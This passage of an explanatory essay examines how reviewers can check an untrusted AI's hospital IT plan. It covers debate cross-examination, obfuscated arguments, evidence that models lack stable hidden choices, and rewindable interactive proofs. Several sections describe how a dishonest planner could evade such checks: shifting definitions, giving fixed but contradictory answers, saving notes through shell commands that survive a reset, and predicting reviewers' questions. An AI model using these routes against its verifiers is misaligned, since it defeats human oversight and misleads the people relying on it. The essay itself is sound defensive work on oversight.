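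The second substitute, which the researchers hadn't tested, uses teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room. If Ann suspects that Ben has adjusted a definition to suit the later argument, Ben's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question Ben did. Ann's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins.

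Commenters on the proposal found several weaknesses. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing. One commenter called this a fatal flaw. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, so a dishonest debater could issue one just to pass on information.

Another suggestion was to ask a yes-or-no question and end the debate if the two partners' answers differ. But a debater could then win by asking a question so obscure that two honest partners would disagree, and a dishonest pair could agree to always say yes. Randomly reversing the question, so that one partner hears "Is it a dog?" and the other "Is it not a dog?", would defeat that strategy.

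Most of these objections matter less for an AI, which a developer can restore exactly. The obscure question is still a problem, because ten copies of an honest planner may disagree about something its plan doesn't cover. Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might produce strange or unstable behaviour, because they suspected that the game set up by cross-examination has no equilibrium. It rewards a debater for agreeing with its own earlier copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of it.

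### Steps that leave things open

Unlike an ambiguous step, which has two meanings, a vague step may have no settled meaning until someone asks about it. The planner can then fill in the missing detail, as it could with the typed-in allergies in step 62. Cross-examination doesn't prevent this, because even a copy of the planner from Thursday, which knows nothing of the later conversation, can tell from the question what is missing. The reviewer would learn more by asking several copies to list every kind of entry that step 62 copies, and seeing whether they mention typed-in allergies without a hint.

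The hospital can deal with vague steps by recording each answer as the planner gives it, or by requiring full detail before the questions start. Recording answers takes little work and stops the planner from changing its account later, but it clarifies only the steps that the reviewer asks about. If ten of the 100 steps are vague and she draws 20 at random, the planner fills in two of the vague ones on average. The other eight stay vague, and the vagueness has not counted against the plan.

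Under the stricter rule, a plan fails the check if the filed text doesn't already contain the answer. The same 20 draws then catch at least one of the ten vague steps 90% of the time. The planner has to write more, but an AI can do that quickly, and the reviewer only has to read the parts she draws.

However, a plan can always be more detailed. "Copy typed-in allergies" leaves open what happens to misspelled ones, and an instruction about misspellings leaves open which list of drug names to use. If every step needs five such details, and each of those needs five more, a 100-step plan needs 3,000 details. Barnes's list of claims failed for the same reason. A rule that rejected every plan with a gap would reject nearly every good plan.

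A workable compromise is to require the plan to have enough detail to decide whether it meets each of the hospital's requirements, and to record the planner's answers about finer details. If step 62 is a program, the reviewer can settle many questions about those details by running it on test records.

### Is there a settled plan to ask about?

Cross-examination works best if the earlier copy already had a meaning in mind, but the guessing games described earlier suggest that language models may not have one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) made the same point earlier with Twenty Questions. A chatbot that is supposed to be thinking of an object makes one up at the end to fit its yes-or-no answers, and it may name a different object if the user regenerates the last reply. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this to a version of the game that the physicist John Wheeler described,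 in which the players secretly agree not to choose an object and only make sure that each answer fits the earlier ones.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten options. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which option the model had chosen. Most models changed their choice at least once in every game, often without any visible contradiction. When the options were numbers, GPT-4o's choice changed on 43% of turns, yet a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers during the game. In the yes-or-no game from *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, far more than a reviewer would have time to ask.

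In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the models had never chosen, so such results don't show them changing their minds. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". A model's internal state depends on the text so far, and that text was the same in every run, so the state couldn't hold a choice that differed between runs. Yet when asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the context, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, and the changes that Luo and colleagues observed almost disappeared.

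A model can therefore keep to a decision once it is in the text. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can't reliably keep to a secret decision without some private record. If the visible letters fit two words, a model that sees only the public conversation has the same chance of giving any particular reply whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it can't always be right about both.

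Baldelli and colleagues also tested four models by copying games of Hangman after four turns. They asked one copy to reveal the secret word and the others about different words that fit. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Models without private notes passed 2–12% of the time. When they kept their private reasoning from earlier turns, which standard chat services discard, they passed 82–98% of the time, and the best version with a short private memory always passed. The hospital should therefore save the planner's private reasoning along with the plan, because a copy restored without it may have lost decisions the planner had already made.

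Models also prepare for some words before they write them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to rhyme with "grab it" and ended its line with "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the model's internal features for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of similar planning in 23 open models.

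Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that this ability grows with model size in one family, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that a model can contain information about a coming word without using it to plan.

Some decisions come before the reasoning that appears to lead to them. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could tell from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they flipped the decision by altering the activations, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found that models typically settle on an answer well before their written reasoning ends. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are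 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Even a complete set of saved notes may therefore leave out some of a planner's decisions.

A rhyme or a tool call is a single decision, and none of these experiments shows a model holding the unwritten details of a 100-step plan. But the copies may still agree about step 80. The model in Shkolnikov's game had little reason to prefer one option to another, but a planner that scheduled the wiping for 10 p.m. has a reason to read "after backup" as "after the copying", and all its copies might say so. If they disagree, the reviewer learns that the plan doesn't settle the question, but she can't conclude that the planner lied. The planner should then rewrite the step, and the hospital should review the new version.

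### Flaws that nobody can locate

Cross-examination can expose a planner that shifts its definitions. It doesn't help when every term is clear but the argument contains an error that neither side can find. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets had to reach the same distance, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

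A hospital planner could make such an argument about time. Suppose it claims that the switch will take 50 hours, and backs this with estimates for 1,000 small consecutive tasks. Similar switches have taken 70 hours, so both the planner and the reviewer have good reason to think the total is too low. But a 20-hour error spread over 1,000 tasks is only 72 seconds per task, and nobody can tell that a particular estimate is 72 seconds too short. Restored copies would give the same 1,000 numbers every time.

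Honest arguments face a related difficulty because a critic can claim that any long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and a judge who can't check every step can't tell whether the critic is right. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't firmly established that dishonest debaters can exploit this in general, but that she was pessimistic. She said the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped. In the hospital's case, a full rehearsal on a copy of the records would show roughly how long the switch takes, even if nobody found out which estimates were wrong.

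## Can resetting the AI between questions replace a commitment?

Cross-examination restores an AI to an earlier point in a debate to settle what one statement meant. A verifier that controls the AI's computer can do the same before every question. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build a proof system called a rewindable interactive proof. The verifier lets the AI work out its full answer and saves its state. It then asks for one piece of the answer, restores the saved state and asks for another. The AI doesn't remember the earlier questions, so its answer about piece 7 can't depend on what the verifier asked about piece 3.

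Resetting the AI to the same saved state before each question holds it to a single set of answers if it always responds to the same question from that state in the same way. The saved state then determines its reply to every question the verifier could ask. A hash tree has a similar effect, but the AI has to compute and hash the full answer before the questions start. With resets, it doesn't have to send or hash the full answer, and it can wait to compute some pieces until the verifier asks for them.

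Resetting the AI between questions is like questioning two lunch partners in separate rooms. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. Guan and colleagues show that a verifier can run any such proof on one AI with resets, without increasing the error. The reverse is much less efficient. Two isolated provers can imitate a review with 20 resets, but the maximum error rises from one third to about 97%.

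### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns computations that rely on an oracle, such as a human expert or a database. A computation is ε-robust on a given input if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. A false answer may change the later questions, but the answers to those questions count as changed only if they are also false.

In outline, the protocol works like this:

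1. The AI carries out the computation and records every judgment it used and every intermediate result. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that any change affects many places, and keeps it to itself.
2. The verifier saves the AI's state.
3. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the encoded record, restoring the state before each request. From these it checks that the recorded judgments lead to the claimed result.
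4. The verifier picks some of the recorded judgments at random and asks the expert or the database about those. It rejects the result if any answer differs from the record.

The full version of step 3 takes several rounds, and each has its own saved state.

If the claimed result is false but follows from the recorded judgments, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of those judgments are false, so a small random sample will probably include a false one. According to the theorem, an honest AI always passes, and a dishonest one passes at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The verifier needs about 1.8/ε answers from the expert or database (18 if ε is 10%), no matter how many the computation used.

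The one-third limit on error is the sum of three smaller limits. The AI has at most a 1/12 chance of passing with an invalid record, and at most a 1/12 chance of misreporting the sampled part of a valid one. The chance that the sample misses every false judgment is at most 1/6, since with 18 draws and ε at 10% it is at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Thirteen runs, each starting from a fresh reset, reduce the total error to less than one in a million and require 234 answers.

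The verifier also has to process a description of the whole computation once in advance. It can reuse the result whenever it applies the same computation to new inputs.

### 76 questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that took only six pixels of a digit as input and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit.

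The number of votes ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 classifier answers to keep the error below about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰). The median hardly changed because the typical majority was equally robust at every size, with ε at about 30%. Compared with counting the votes directly at the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long.

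The researchers chose 50 images whose majorities were fairly robust, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are robust. They also point out that a simple majority doesn't require a prover, because the verifier could estimate it by sampling about 76 votes itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next.

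A second experiment used Flock, a fast proof system for a computation without an oracle, which commits to its proofs with a hash tree. When Guan and colleagues replaced the commitment with resets, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. It no longer had to hash anything, and it could leave part of the encoding unfinished until the verifier asked for it. It could also use a lower security setting because it got only one attempt per review. Flock's original prover derives its challenges from a hash, so it can retry in private.

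Resets also don't rely on unproven assumptions about cryptography. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain search problems are. If those results hold, they also lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. This makes it harder to be confident in unproven assumptions, though none of it is an attack on a hash function in use.

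### Checking a single AI without resets

Chen and colleagues studied robust computations with one untrusted AI that the verifier can't reset, so they needed other ways to stop the AI from adapting its answers.

| Protocol | What keeps the answers fixed | Does it withstand unlimited computing power? | What the verifier's work depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Checksums, if later questions depend on earlier answers | Yes | The input's length, 1/ε and the size of the computation |
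| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | A hash tree | No | The input's length and 1/ε |
| Guan and colleagues | Resets | Yes, if the resets are complete | The input's and output's length and 1/ε, after the preparation |

Without cryptography, part of the verifier's work grows with ε times the number of judgments times the number of sequential steps. For a million judgments, an ε of 10% and 100 sequential steps, that product is ten million. If the judgments come in five layers, each depending on the one before, the verifier's work and the number of judgments it has to check both rise roughly fivefold.

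The version with a hash tree requires much less work from the verifier. The AI hashes all the judgments it used, proves that the result follows from them, and opens a random few. But an AI with enough computing power to find hash collisions could cheat. In their proof that this protocol is secure, Chen and colleagues imagine restarting the AI just after it sends the hash to recover the judgments behind it. With resets, the verifier actually restarts the AI, so the hash is unnecessary.

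### Is a judgment of a plan robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to expect robustness when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful.

The hospital's plan is a difficult case for this argument. If the plan is good only when all 100 steps are good, one false judgment about step 62 can change the verdict, so the theorem's formula requires checking all 100.

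The hospital could make the rule robust by approving any plan with at least 90 good steps. The planner would have to misreport at least ten judgments to get a plan with only 80 good steps approved, and the formula would require a sample of only 20. But a plan whose only flaw is in step 62 would pass even if the planner reported every judgment truthfully.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem either. If five people judge each step and the majority decides, three false judgments out of 500 are enough to hide the flaw in step 62. The computation is still correct with two false judgments, or 0.4%, so the formula requires checking 448 of the 500. Having one person judge every step once would be much quicker.

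The theorem also treats the oracle as a fixed function, which gives the same answer to the same question whatever anyone asked before. But a pharmacist may judge the same step differently late in a long review, or after seeing a similar problem elsewhere.

An honest planner would have trouble too, because it has to record what the expert would say about every step, including those she never judges. If it predicts her judgments correctly 95% of the time, it would get all 18 sampled judgments right only 40% of the time, so the hospital would reject most honest results. The hospital could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample to keep the same protection.

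Finally, someone must write down how the judgments combine into a verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where the verifier has no description of the computation it wants to check. The hospital has no such description for "this plan is good", but it might have one for a narrower question, such as how many nurses each ward needs on Saturday night, calculated from thousands of estimates of how long individual tasks take. If a few wrong estimates barely affect the answer, the protocol could save a lot of checking.

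### Fixed answers that contradict each other

The hospital could also use resets without the rest of the protocol. It would save the planner's state on Thursday, restore it before each of the reviewer's questions, and compare the answers. The reviewer could still follow up on a suspicious answer, since only the planner forgets the conversation.

The planner's answers would be fixed in advance but might still conflict. For example, the planner could decide on Thursday to read "after backup" in step 80 one way for questions about Monday morning and the other way for questions about lost data. Neither reply depends on earlier questions, so resetting the planner between questions would not prevent the conflict. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the verifier asks for numbered positions in an encoded record, and a record that contradicts itself will probably fail the checks. A plan in ordinary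 language has no such encoding, so the reviewer has to notice the conflict herself.

### Memory that survives the reset

The guarantee fails if the AI can write to storage that the verifier doesn't restore. The AI could keep a list of the questions there and read it before each answer.

Existing rewind features can let information survive a reset. In Claude Code, a user can return to an earlier point in the conversation and undo edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, this doesn't undo changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code can start. Changes from other sessions also usually remain. If the planner had used a shell command to write "she asked about backups" to a file, the restored copy could read it. Anthropic designed the feature for recovering from mistakes, not for testing an untrusted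 agent.

It is safer to run the planner in a virtual machine with no network connection, make a fresh copy for each question and delete that copy afterwards. The hospital can do this only if it controls the machine. If an outside contractor runs the planner, the hospital can send the same text again but can't easily confirm that nothing else carried over. A hash or a saved copy of the plan works even when someone else runs the planner.

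### The same state, different answers

A complete reset must also restore the source of the AI's randomness. Language models usually choose each word or part of a word by chance, using a program called a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model call is repeatable only if the generator's state, the model, its input, the method of choosing words and the numerical details of the computation all stay the same. Live databases and web pages can also make an agent behave differently.

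A contradiction is harder to interpret if the saved state doesn't include the AI's random choices. If an honest planner reads "after backup" in either of two senses with equal probability each time, answers from two restored copies will conflict half the time. Guan and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the saved state to include those choices.

Turning off random choice may not be enough to make an AI repeat its answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of reusing calculations from earlier requests, which many servers do by default to save time. The model always picked the most probable next word, and the server handled one request at a time. Even so, for a small model in a compressed format, reusing calculations changed the course of 82.5% of multi-step tasks compared with computing everything afresh. This happened because tiny rounding differences occasionally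 changed a word and then everything after it.

Every repeated run matched exactly when the server reused no stored calculations. Runs that did reuse them also matched when the researchers restored the calculations to the same state each time. In one server program, the command to erase stored calculations reported success but left them in place, so a reviewer who trusted such a command could wrongly believe she had reset the planner.

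Requiring repeatable answers can slow down a busy shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed repeatable output reduced the speed of a whole batch by 56%. A hospital with 20 questions could avoid much of this slowdown by using its own machine and handling one question at a time.

The hospital could test its setup by asking a question, resetting the AI, asking several others, then resetting it again and repeating the first question. If the answers differ, the reset was incomplete. A match is weaker evidence that the reset worked, because a planner with a hidden list of questions could recognise the repeat and give the same answer.

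### What the planner knew before the save

Even a perfect reset leaves the planner with the information it had when the hospital saved its state. A planner that predicts questions about backups and staffing can still get those steps right and leave the typed-in allergies out of step 62. If none of Friday's 20 questions concerns that step, 20 complete resets won't reveal the omission, and neither would a hash.

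Guan and colleagues' proof has the same limit. The verifier must choose its sample independently of the answers the AI has fixed. An AI that knew the sample beforehand could keep its false judgments outside it and always pass, as in Goldwasser and Kalai's majority example.

Resets make it harder to guess later questions from earlier ones. For example, if the reviewer asks about a random run of 20 neighbouring steps and resets the planner between questions, no copy learns where the run started. A bank of 500 questions would also last longer, because the planner would forget each review. However, the developer might train the next version on records of past reviews, and that version could start with a good idea of what the hospital asks.

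The hospital should therefore save the planner's state first and roll the dice for the questions afterwards.
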